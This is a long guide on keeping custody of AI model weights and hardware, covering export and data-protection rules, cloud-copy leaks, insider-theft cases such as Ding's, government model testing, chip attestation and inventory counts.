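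The draft therefore treats moving a model differently from using it to answer questions. A Chinese company could serve customers in Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai without a licence, but might need one to install the same model on a server in Malaysia. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft already has some effect because exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list is in force.

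On a trip like the one in March 2025, the training data leaves China and the model comes back, so the model is an import. The draft would matter if the engineers also carried a partly trained model or a listed training method on their drives, or if the company later left the finished model running in Malaysia.

### Personal data

Training datasets often contain information about people, and data-protection laws apply to that information whether or not export controls do. Encryption helps much less under these laws than under the US export rule.

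The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in effect since 8 April 2025, prohibits some transactions that would give China, Russia and four other countries, or people connected with them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. It allows other such transactions only if they meet security requirements. "Bulk" can mean health records of 10,000 people, precise locations of 1,000 devices or genomes of 100 people. Data counts towards these totals even if it is encrypted or the names have been removed. Because the rule is about giving access, an American who takes a dataset to Beijing and brings it home without anyone there gaining access may not have breached it. Hiring a contractor there to label the data may breach it.

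The European Union allows companies to transfer personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, and otherwise mostly requires safeguards such as a standard contract with the recipient. Encrypted personal data is still personal data, so the same rules apply. When employees on a business trip abroad use their employer's data on a laptop, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, does not consider this a transfer, because the data has not gone to another organisation. The employer must still protect the data against the risks of the country being visited. Leaving a copy with a foreign data centre would be a transfer.

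Since 2024, companies in China have needed a government security assessment if they send abroad personal information on more than a million people in a year, sensitive information on 10,000, or any data the authorities class as important. The 80 TB in the suitcases were spreadsheets, images and video clips, which could easily include people's faces and names. Huang and Lin do not say whether the company had an assessment.

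A developer can avoid much of this by recording in the register whether an artefact contains personal data and whose. The field is as useful for models as for datasets, because models can memorise parts of their training data, and someone who obtains the weights may be able to extract that data.

### One drive, three journeys

Suppose the developer of the example model is American and sends drive PX-204417, which holds the encrypted 2 TB container, on one of three journeys in December 2026. The weights are unpublished and don't fall into any special category.

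| | To London | To Singapore | To Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Marta Dolan, US citizen | Owen Blake, British citizen on a US work visa | Priya Nair, US citizen |
| Route | Direct | One night in Hong Kong | Direct |
| Who can decrypt | Receiving office, once it has two key shares | Receiving office, once it has two key shares | Nair, who knows the passphrase |
| Encryption exclusion | Applies | Doubtful | Does not apply |
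| Licence for the weights | Not normally | Not normally | Depends on who receives them |

Dolan's journey meets all four conditions, so taking the encrypted weights to London is not an export. The export occurs when the London office opens the container, and weights classed as EAR99 can go to Britain without a licence. Dolan is more likely to have difficulty at the airport. If a customs officer cuts the seal and takes the drive into another room for half an hour, someone could copy everything on it while it is out of her sight. She should note the officer's name and the times, fit a spare seal whose number Site A already has, and report the gap in custody before anyone releases a key share. The developer can then destroy the shares and send another drive. Dolan can't open the container even if the officer orders her to, which protects the model but may mean a long wait.

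Blake may carry the drive despite his nationality, because he can't read it. But the night in Hong Kong might count as storing the data in a D:5 country. If it does, the trip is an ordinary export, though EAR99 weights would still not normally need a licence. The stopover would have been a serious mistake under category 4E091, and would be again if the government brought back a similar control. It is also bad for custody, because the drive spends a night in a hotel where a capable state could reach it. A direct flight to Singapore avoids both problems.

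Nair is taking the drive to show the model to a Chinese partner. She intends to store the data in China, so the encryption exclusion doesn't apply and the trip is an export. The developer has to check that the partner is not on a US blacklist and will not use the model for a prohibited purpose, such as work for Chinese military intelligence. If the partner passes both checks, she can probably go without a licence. Until 19 November, however, a written regulation would have required one if the model was over the training threshold.

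Nair's journey may therefore be legal, but it is by far the most dangerous of the three, because she knows the passphrase and someone could make her reveal it. The developer should not approve the trip. It should run the same checks on the partner and then let the partner try the model over the internet. If she goes anyway and the partner's engineers fine-tune the model while she is there, the version she brings home may contain technology on China's draft list, and someone may have to register it with the Chinese authorities before she flies back.

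## Controlling copies made by upload and held by others

Uploading a file gives another company a copy of it. Suppose Marta Dolan uploads the example model's 2 TB of weights to a cloud storage service. She keeps her own copy, and the provider's servers write a second one. They usually replicate it on other machines, often in other buildings, so that a failed disk doesn't destroy it. The provider may keep backups as well. Dolan sees one file in her account and can't tell how many copies the provider holds. If she deletes the file, the service may keep it in a recycle bin for weeks and in backups for longer.

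The provider knows which account uploaded the file and which accounts downloaded it, but not whether Dolan had approval or where a downloaded copy went next. Jonas Weber checks the seal and signs when he receives a drive, whereas a storage service accepts any file sent from a valid account.

Dolan can encrypt the weights before uploading them so that the provider can't read them. This works well for backups, but not for a company that will run the model, because its servers need the decrypted weights in memory.

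### Who answers for each copy

A cloud provider typically takes responsibility for its buildings and disks and leaves the customer responsible for accounts and settings. Each uploaded copy therefore needs a custodian at the developer, even though the developer has no physical access to the disk. When a contractor or evaluator receives its own copy, a named person there should take over custody of it.

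| Route | Who gains a copy | Custodian | Who has the log of later access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's personal cloud account | Employee and provider | The employee, without authority | Provider |
| Developer's rented cloud storage | Provider | Named account owner at the developer | Provider, usually shared with the developer |
| Private page on a model-sharing site | The site and anyone admitted | Named page owner at the developer | The site |
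| Storage link | Anyone who has the link and uses it | Creator of the link, for the original only | Owner of the storage, if logging is on |
| Contractor | Contractor, its staff and its own providers | Person named in the contract | Contractor |
| Outside evaluator given the weights | Evaluator | Named person at the evaluator | Evaluator |

A storage link gives the least control of these routes, because whoever created it may never learn who used it. It is easier to identify who is responsible for a contractor's copy, but the contractor probably rents storage too, so a third company holds the files under a contract the developer has never seen.

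### A theft at Google that took 19 months to find

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took documents about the company's AI hardware and software by uploading them to a personal cloud account. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains large models. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, dates his uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

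According to The Wire China, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google account. The files covered Google's AI chips, its systems of Nvidia chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up and later founded his own company in China.

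Google's software was tracking about six million uploads and downloads a day. If it flagged only one in 10,000, investigators would have 600 alerts to check each day, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes per alert. Ding's uploads were also hard to recognise. A member of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting had removed details the software relied on, such as the authors' identifiers and the original folder.

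In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December, not knowing that he was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices. The statement, as The Wire China describes it, arguably did not cover the cloud account where the files were. The investigator closed the case. The dates in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* indicate that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his personal computer days after the interview.

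Google discovered the rest because someone outside the company reported in late December that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within an hour and then found hundreds of uploads in its logs. The next morning Ding deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it, but the laptop's logs recorded the deletion. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

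Google found the theft 19 months after the first upload, although it had the relevant logs. Establishing the size of the theft took longer. Prosecutors alleged more than 500 files in March 2024 and more than 1,000 in February 2025, and The Wire China reports over 1,200 documents, with more than 14,000 pages.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing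 AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

A theft of weights should be easier to notice, because 2 TB leaving one laptop is unusual, unless the employee spreads the upload over many days. Uploading the example model's 400 files at one 5 GB file a day would take 400 days. Ding uploaded files over 346 days, and Google took almost eight more months to discover them.

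Elon Musk's company xAI says it caught a similar transfer within about three weeks, rather than 19 months. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, it alleged that an engineer, Xuechen Li, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system in late July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI says it found the transfer through a routine review of security logs. Three weeks is still ample time to make further copies.

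### Copies that recipients passed on

The best-known leaks of model weights began with copies that the developer had given out on purpose. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to redistribute them. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent can pass pieces of it to others, so Meta could not end the leak by getting one website to remove it. The four models had about 118 billion parameters in total and took up roughly 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download in just over five hours.

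In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said the leaked copy was compressed and contained a watermark, or hidden mark. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the mark can show whose copy leaked, even if the file no longer matches its recorded hash. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer.

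Neither Mistral nor Meta could get its weights back. Mistral could at least question a known recipient, but Meta had given the same files to many people, which made it much harder to work out who was responsible.

Contractors can expose files without meaning to. Scale AI prepares training data for other AI companies. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and outsiders could edit some of them. Scale responded by turning off public sharing on its systems. Even perfect records of the clients' own uploads would not have shown these links, because Scale's staff created them.

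### A storage link valid until 2051

Microsoft's AI researchers made a similar mistake with much more data. They published image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a link to download them from Microsoft's cloud storage. In June 2023, the security company Wiz found that the link opened the entire storage account. It exposed 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

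The link also let visitors change and delete files. An attacker could have replaced one of the public models with a poisoned version, and people who downloaded it would have thought it came from Microsoft.

The link had first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. When that date came, someone renewed it until October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, almost three years after it first appeared, and said the link had exposed no customer data.

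According to Wiz, Microsoft's storage service keeps no central list of these links, because the user's own computer creates them by signing a short text with the account's key, so an administrator can't count them. To cancel one, the administrator has to replace the key, which also cancels every other link signed with it. The researchers could have avoided much of the risk by keeping the public models in a separate storage account.

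### Evidence from uploads and from drives

An upload can leave records on the sender's laptop, the employer's network and the recipient's server. Someone who controls the laptop may be able to erase the records there, but usually not the others. When someone copies a file to a drive instead, the laptop may record the copying, but nothing records where the drive goes afterwards unless its holder keeps a log.

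To find out what someone has copied, investigators may have to find and seize the devices that hold the files, as agents had to in an American defence case. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, copied more than 3,600 files from his employer to personal storage devices. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 46 months, according to the Justice Department.

Upload records can identify a recipient. When Ding applied to a Chinese start-up programme, he uploaded a demonstration video and made it visible to anyone with the link. Three days later, according to The Wire China, logs showed an executive of the programme opening it. Google's office records were less reliable, because Ding had given his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office while Ding was in China. His laptop's network address should have revealed where he was, but Google didn't compare the two records.

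The company that runs the receiving service often holds the most useful log. Ding's personal account was with Google, so his employer also ran the service that received the files. Had he used another company's service, Google could have seen the files leave but not what happened to them next. A provider will not normally open a customer's private account at an employer's request, so the developer may need a court order, and the provider may have deleted its logs by the time the order arrives. If Google had kept its own upload logs for only 90 days, it would already have deleted the records of the main uploads when the tip came in.

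Even a complete access log may not show why someone copied files. The logs proved that Ding had made the copies, but the jury had to infer his purpose. At the trial, prosecutors had no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anybody or opened them after uploading them. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

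### What the controls cost

A developer can allow uploads only to approved destinations. This is harder than blocking a list of websites, because an employee's work and personal accounts may be with the same service. Blocking Google Drive by its address would have stopped Google's staff from doing their jobs. The filter has to identify which account is signed in, which often means inspecting encrypted traffic, including employees' private messages. Engineers also need many outside sites, and if approval for a new one takes a week, some will use their own phones instead.

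Logging uploads takes much less work than reading the logs. A good compromise is to check every upload from machines that can reach weights, and to monitor other machines only for warning signs, such as a large total over several months. A daily limit would miss someone sending 5 GB a day, but a running total would reach 150 GB in the first month. Documents like Ding's are too small for a running total to catch, so the monitoring software has to recognise their contents.

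Expiring links take little effort, but their time limits and permissions need to be chosen sensibly. The example model takes 4.4 hours to download at 1 gigabit a second, so a link that lasts 24 hours gives a recipient time for several attempts. The link should give read-only access to the 400 files and nothing else. If the time limit is too short, people will ask the developer for renewals every day, and someone may eventually set the expiry date to 2051 to stop the requests. Expiry doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

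Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for an employee to upload files secretly, provided the software won't send them without it. If colleagues have to approve every upload, they will soon stop reading the requests. It makes more sense to require approval for weights, confidential datasets and any new recipient, and to let routine files go to previously approved destinations without it. The approver should see the destination account and the list of files, because a description such as "evaluation materials for partner" could mean almost anything.

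A contract can deal with copies beyond the developer's reach. It should:

- name the recipient's custodian and the places where the files may be;
- forbid onward copying without written permission, including to the recipient's own contractors;
- require the recipient to keep access logs for an agreed period and show them on request;
- set a date for deletion and a deadline for reporting a suspected leak.

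Large cloud companies may refuse to change their standard terms, and small contractors may not be able to keep such logs. A contract also can't stop a leak. LLaMA's terms forbade redistribution, but the weights still became public, and the terms then gave Meta grounds to complain. A small contractor couldn't pay for the loss if it leaked a model that cost a hundred million dollars to train.

The most effective control is to let people query the model on the developer's servers instead of giving them a copy, so that there is no second set of weights to look after. The developer can close an account immediately, but it has to trust a recipient to delete a copy.

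Access of this kind restricts research, however. Outside evaluators may want to examine the model's internal calculations or train it further to see whether its safeguards can be removed. The developer can build tools for this, but the evaluators then depend on those tools being accurate and complete. The developer can also see the test questions, which is a problem if it might train the model to do well on them. A government agency may not be allowed to send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers.

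### Government testing of unreleased models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

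NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

It doesn't disclose where the weights are during a test or who answers for them. "Providing" a model could mean any of the following:

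| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Natural custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators connect to the developer's servers | With the developer | Developer |
| The developer installs the model on a government computer | With the government | Named official at the agency |
| The developer runs its own locked machine in a government building | With the government, under the developer's control | Named employee of the developer, with an official responsible for the room |

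CAISI may use all three. Classified testing makes the first less likely, unless the developer has its own servers approved for classified work. The difference matters more than usual because a thief who stole a version without safeguards would not have to remove them.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a second voluntary route. Developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. The order leaves the details to a framework that agencies were to design with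 the developers.

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in early August but declined to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the reviews.

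The word "stored" suggests that the government would sometimes hold weights, though a high-security environment could belong to the developer. The access logs are a good sign, but they might not record an administrator making a backup. If the logs are classified, the developer may be unable to read them, and so could not check what had happened to its own model.

The public also can't tell how many agencies or companies are involved. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director has not named the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set and apply the standard for covered models, and for setting no public criteria for trusted partners.

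Those criteria will affect custody if partners can receive copies. The order also calls for making covered models available, where appropriate, to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Its word "access" covers both querying a model on the developer's servers and receiving the weights. Letting a rural hospital query the model is reasonable, but giving it the weights would be reckless because it could not protect them from a foreign intelligence service.

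If a government copy goes missing, a developer can't rely on the order, because it creates no rights enforceable against the United States. Any remedy would have to come from a separate agreement or another law. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor could usefully compare a company's list of delivered models with the government's receipts, but would need the agency's permission to see the receipts.

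Keeping the tests secret is legitimate, since a published list of buildings holding unreleased models would help thieves. The custody terms could still be public, because a standard agreement could state who becomes custodian on delivery, whether backups are allowed, who may inspect the logs and what happens on day 31 without naming a model or a building. If the logs have to stay classified, the developer could send an employee with a security clearance to read them on site and report back only whether every copy is accounted for.

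## Tracking accelerators, servers and unknown devices

Every copy of a model is stored on some machine, and machines are easier to track than files because nobody can duplicate them. But a server sent for repair can carry data out of the building, and anyone can label one machine with another's serial number.

### From factory to scrap

Manufacturers give a serial number to each server and to most of the parts inside it. Suppose the developer runs the example model on 300 servers, each with eight accelerators and eight drives. A register of servers has 300 entries, and one that includes the accelerators and drives has 5,100. The longer register is worth the trouble because the shorter one would not show that an accelerator or drive was missing. An accelerator can sell for tens of thousands of dollars and fits in a rucksack, and a drive may hold the whole model.

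At each stage of a machine's life, the developer needs a second record, from a different source, to compare with its own.

| Stage | What the register records | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Serial numbers of the server and its parts | Manufacturer's shipping list |
| Installation | Rack, slot, date and installer | Serial numbers the running machine reports |
| Repair | Part removed, part fitted and reason | Manufacturer's receipt for the old part |
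| Resale | Buyer, date and proof of erasure | Buyer's receipt and payment |
| Scrap | Date and contractor | Recycler's certificate, listing serial numbers |

The shipping list should come separately from the goods, for the same reason that Marta Dolan sends the seal number by message. If the list matches the delivery, the expected parts have arrived, but someone may have tampered with them on the way. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST draft SP 800-239, that attackers, including states, target servers and accelerators in the supply chain to install backdoors. Firmware, the built-in software that starts a component, is a good hiding place because malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. Staff should therefore compare a server's firmware with the manufacturer's approved version before connecting the server to the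 cluster.

Once a server is running, its baseboard management controller can usually list the installed parts. This controller is a small separate computer on the main circuit board that lets administrators monitor and restart the server remotely. A program can use these lists to compare 5,100 serial numbers with the register every night. An attacker who takes over the controllers can falsify the lists and do much worse damage. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, recommends treating the network that connects the controllers as one of the most sensitive in the building.

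When the developer sells old servers, it should keep the buyer's details for years. If an accelerator from one of them is later found in a country under embargo, investigators will start with its last recorded owner.

### The failed drive in the post

Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. If 1% of the 2,400 drives in the example fail each year, the developer has to replace two a month, and under an ordinary warranty the manufacturer wants the old ones back.

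That drive may contain all 2 TB of the weights, since a server often keeps a local copy of its model to restart quickly. NIST's general catalogue of security controls calls for removing data from equipment before it leaves for outside repair, but a failed drive may not respond to an erase command. If only its control electronics have broken, the data is still in the memory chips, and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to recover it even though the developer can't. The weights can therefore go to a repair depot by ordinary post, on a form that describes a faulty drive, even though sending a copy to Site B required two approvals and a sealed case.

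The developer can prevent this by encrypting every drive from its first day in use and keeping the key elsewhere. It can also pay for a warranty, offered by several server makers, that lets it keep failed drives and destroy them itself. Mailing accelerators is less risky because their main memory loses its contents without power. However, Guo and Tomlinson note that when customers share running accelerators, one may find remnants of another's data if nobody cleared the memory between jobs.

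A technician can also use repairs as cover for theft by recording a working accelerator as faulty, taking it out openly and selling it. Staff should therefore keep its register entry open until the manufacturer confirms that it has received the accelerator with that serial number. The replacement needs the same checks as a new delivery, because it may be a refurbished part that another organisation had for years.

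### Smuggled chips and dummy servers

The best evidence on how people falsify hardware records comes from export cases. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid who would receive them.

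Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation. Associates of one of them allegedly bought chips through intermediaries, who told the sellers that the customers were in the United States or in third countries such as Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently an invented company. The sellers' records showed legitimate sales, and the new labels hid what was in the boxes.

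In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, but did not charge the company. The indictment alleges that a firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

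To pass inspections, the conspirators allegedly set out dummy servers, which looked real but did not work, and used a hair dryer to loosen the labels so that they could move them. If the allegations are true, an inspector who checked only the labels could have found every serial number in its place. The same trick would work on a developer's own auditors if they read labels without switching the servers on.

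### How a chip can prove its identity

A label is easy to move, so a better check relies on a secret inside the chip. Many recent accelerators support a procedure called attestation:

1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a private key in the chip, designed never to leave it, and records the matching public key alongside the serial number.
2. When the chip starts, its hardware hashes the firmware as it loads.
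3. A checking server sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with its private key.
5. The server checks the signature against the public key, and the hashes against the maker's approved list.

The random number stops someone from replaying a recorded answer. A correct answer shows that this chip is working and started with approved firmware. The dummy servers could not have given one because they had no working chips. The part of the chip that produces the answer is an example of what Guo and Tomlinson call a hardware root of trust, a component that other security checks can rely on because nobody can alter it.

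Attestation depends on the manufacturer, which could issue a valid key to a counterfeit chip or have its list of keys stolen. It also covers only the chip, so an accelerator can pass even if its server contains an unregistered drive.

### Checking location from signal delay

A chip that can prove its identity can also give some evidence of where it is. The checking server measures the time between sending the random number and receiving the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

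greatest distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms means the chip is at most 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. A cautious checker should use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links and some new fibres come close to it. This raises the limit to 1,500 km.

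If the checking server is in Singapore and the chip should be just across the border in Malaysia, a reply within 10 ms shows that the chip is not in Hong Kong. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light would need 17 ms for the round trip even in a vacuum. For a chip that should be in Taipei, a 10 ms reply can't rule out the Chinese city of Fuzhou, which is only about 250 km away. Ruling out Fuzhou takes a reply in less than 1.7 ms, which requires a good connection and a checking server in or near Taipei.

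Because an operator can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up, the method can show only that a chip is near a checking server, not that it is far away. If the Malaysian chip takes 30 ms to answer, it may be in Hong Kong, or it may be where it should be, with a congested network slowing its answer. Checking servers in several cities can narrow down the chip's location if the answers are quick.

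A chip that never responds is harder to interpret. It may be in China, in storage or thrown away. It may also be on a network with no outside connection, as the SL5 Standard requires for the most sensitive models. In that case, the server that checks the chip's location would have to be inside the building, and someone would have to vouch for the server's location instead.

The result is also reliable only if the key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could put it in a cheap computer near the checking server and send the chip anywhere. Relaying the messages without the key doesn't work, because the random number still has to travel to the real chip and back.

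Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. The Chinese company whose engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives was renting servers that were in the right country, so all of those servers could have passed. The check also wouldn't alert a developer to copying, since a server can respond in 2 ms while someone copies the weights from its drives.

### Proposals to require location checks in the US

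In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect smuggling. The chip industry's main US trade group, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account. Nvidia had announced in December 2025 that it was developing optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their chips, including their location.

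The proposal is now in the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The bill's text, released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The tracking language comes from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). At the time of writing, no US law requires a location check, but one may soon.

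The Chip Security Act may not require the delay method. Newsroom America reports that a company could comply through inspections of its buildings, its own written assurances or signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version let the Commerce Department choose the method and gave it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knows the date can move things around before the inspectors arrive.

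The Super Micro indictment makes that a serious objection. Written assurances are weaker still, because a smuggler who forges shipping papers will also sign a false assurance. An inspector who arrived unannounced, chose a rack and ran attestation on its chips on the spot would be much harder to fool. The developer of the example model could do this in its own buildings now, without waiting for Congress.

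### The recorder behind the television

Besides tracking machines that are missing or misdescribed, a custodian has to find devices that should not be there. On 30 September 2026, a team at OpenAI that searches for listening devices found one in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was a small circuit board with a microphone, plugged into a USB port on the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

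On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Security cameras had recorded him on several dates near the conference room, which he was not authorized to enter. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that in late September he used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about building and installing recorders and encrypting the audio. The FBI also alleges that on about 5 October he went back into the room and looked behind the television, but the device was no longer there. At about the same time, according to the FBI, he left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder unattended in another room.

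At some point between the discovery and the arrest, OpenAI restricted his access to computers and parts of the office and took his company equipment. Forlini calls his return to the room a breakdown in security, and it may have been. But OpenAI was coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disturbing the investigation, and the footage of his return is now evidence against him.

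Prosecutors brought a single charge against Alfozan, intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in November. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an electronic tag, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*, 2026).

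OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. His lawyers wrote in their request for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for their theory that he stole trade secrets. The prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over, and no jury has heard the case yet. They also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

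An ordinary hardware inventory would probably have missed the recorder. Companies usually find unknown devices by listing everything that responds on their network and checking for devices missing from the register. But a recorder can draw power from a television without joining the network, and OpenAI told Forlini that this one had a means of transferring data designed to evade monitoring. Finding it required a physical search behind the television. A register that concentrates on servers can also easily leave out conference rooms, where people discuss secrets that aren't recorded in any file.

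Network scans are still useful in the data centre if the register is accurate enough. Suppose a scan of the example model's site finds 340 devices and the register lists 300. If staff often forget to register new switches and cameras, they will assume that all 40 extra devices are theirs and miss a planted one among them. If the register is normally right to within one or two devices, they will investigate at once. Blocking unused USB ports and photographing the backs of machines after installation make a planted device easier to spot. Searches, like inspections, should come at irregular times, because an insider can remove a recorder the night before a scheduled search.

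### What the new guidance covers

Neither of the two main American documents of 2026 on data-centre security gives a developer a complete procedure for tracking accelerators, servers or unknown devices. The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the staff and the wider supply chain to a separate project. They call for chain-of-custody records for data, from its arrival at the data centre to its effect on a model's weights, but the draft has no rules for counting hardware or handling portable drives. Neither project covers a failed drive on its way back to the manufacturer. NIST took public comments until 25 September and may add to the final version.

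The review by FAI compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models, and finds that none of them were designed for that purpose. The gaps it lists include weak protection for checkpoints. According to the review, hardware buyers have few suppliers to choose from and so little power to demand better security. The main problem it identifies with physical access is that current standards rarely require enough protection against signals leaking from equipment. None of its six key gaps concerns hardware inventories or portable media.

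FAI advises starting from NIST's general catalogue and adding AI-specific measures, which works well here because the catalogue already covers much of what is needed. Besides MP-5, the transport rule, it includes CM-8, which calls for an inventory of system components that is detailed enough to track them and updated whenever someone installs or removes one. An optional addition, CM-8(3), calls for automatic detection of unauthorised components. A developer that adopts both still has to decide whether devices such as a conference-room television count as components.

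## Counting the holdings and acting when something is missing

A program can check every night which parts a running server contains, but a drive in a safe is switched off, so somebody has to open the safe and look. Suppose the developer of the example model keeps 400 portable drives in safes at its two sites. Regular counts show whether the register still matches their contents, and the developer needs a plan for what to do if it doesn't.

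### Comparing the register with the shelf

The counters need to know how many drives to expect. If the last count found 396, and since then staff have added 12, sent 3 to a contractor and destroyed 5, the safes should hold:

396 + 12 − 3 − 5 = 400

If 400 drives are registered, a count of 399 shows that something is wrong, but a drive could still be missing at a count of 400 if an unregistered one has taken its place. The counters therefore have to compare serial numbers in both directions. They look for every registered drive to find losses, and they look up every drive on the shelves in the register to find copies that nobody approved.

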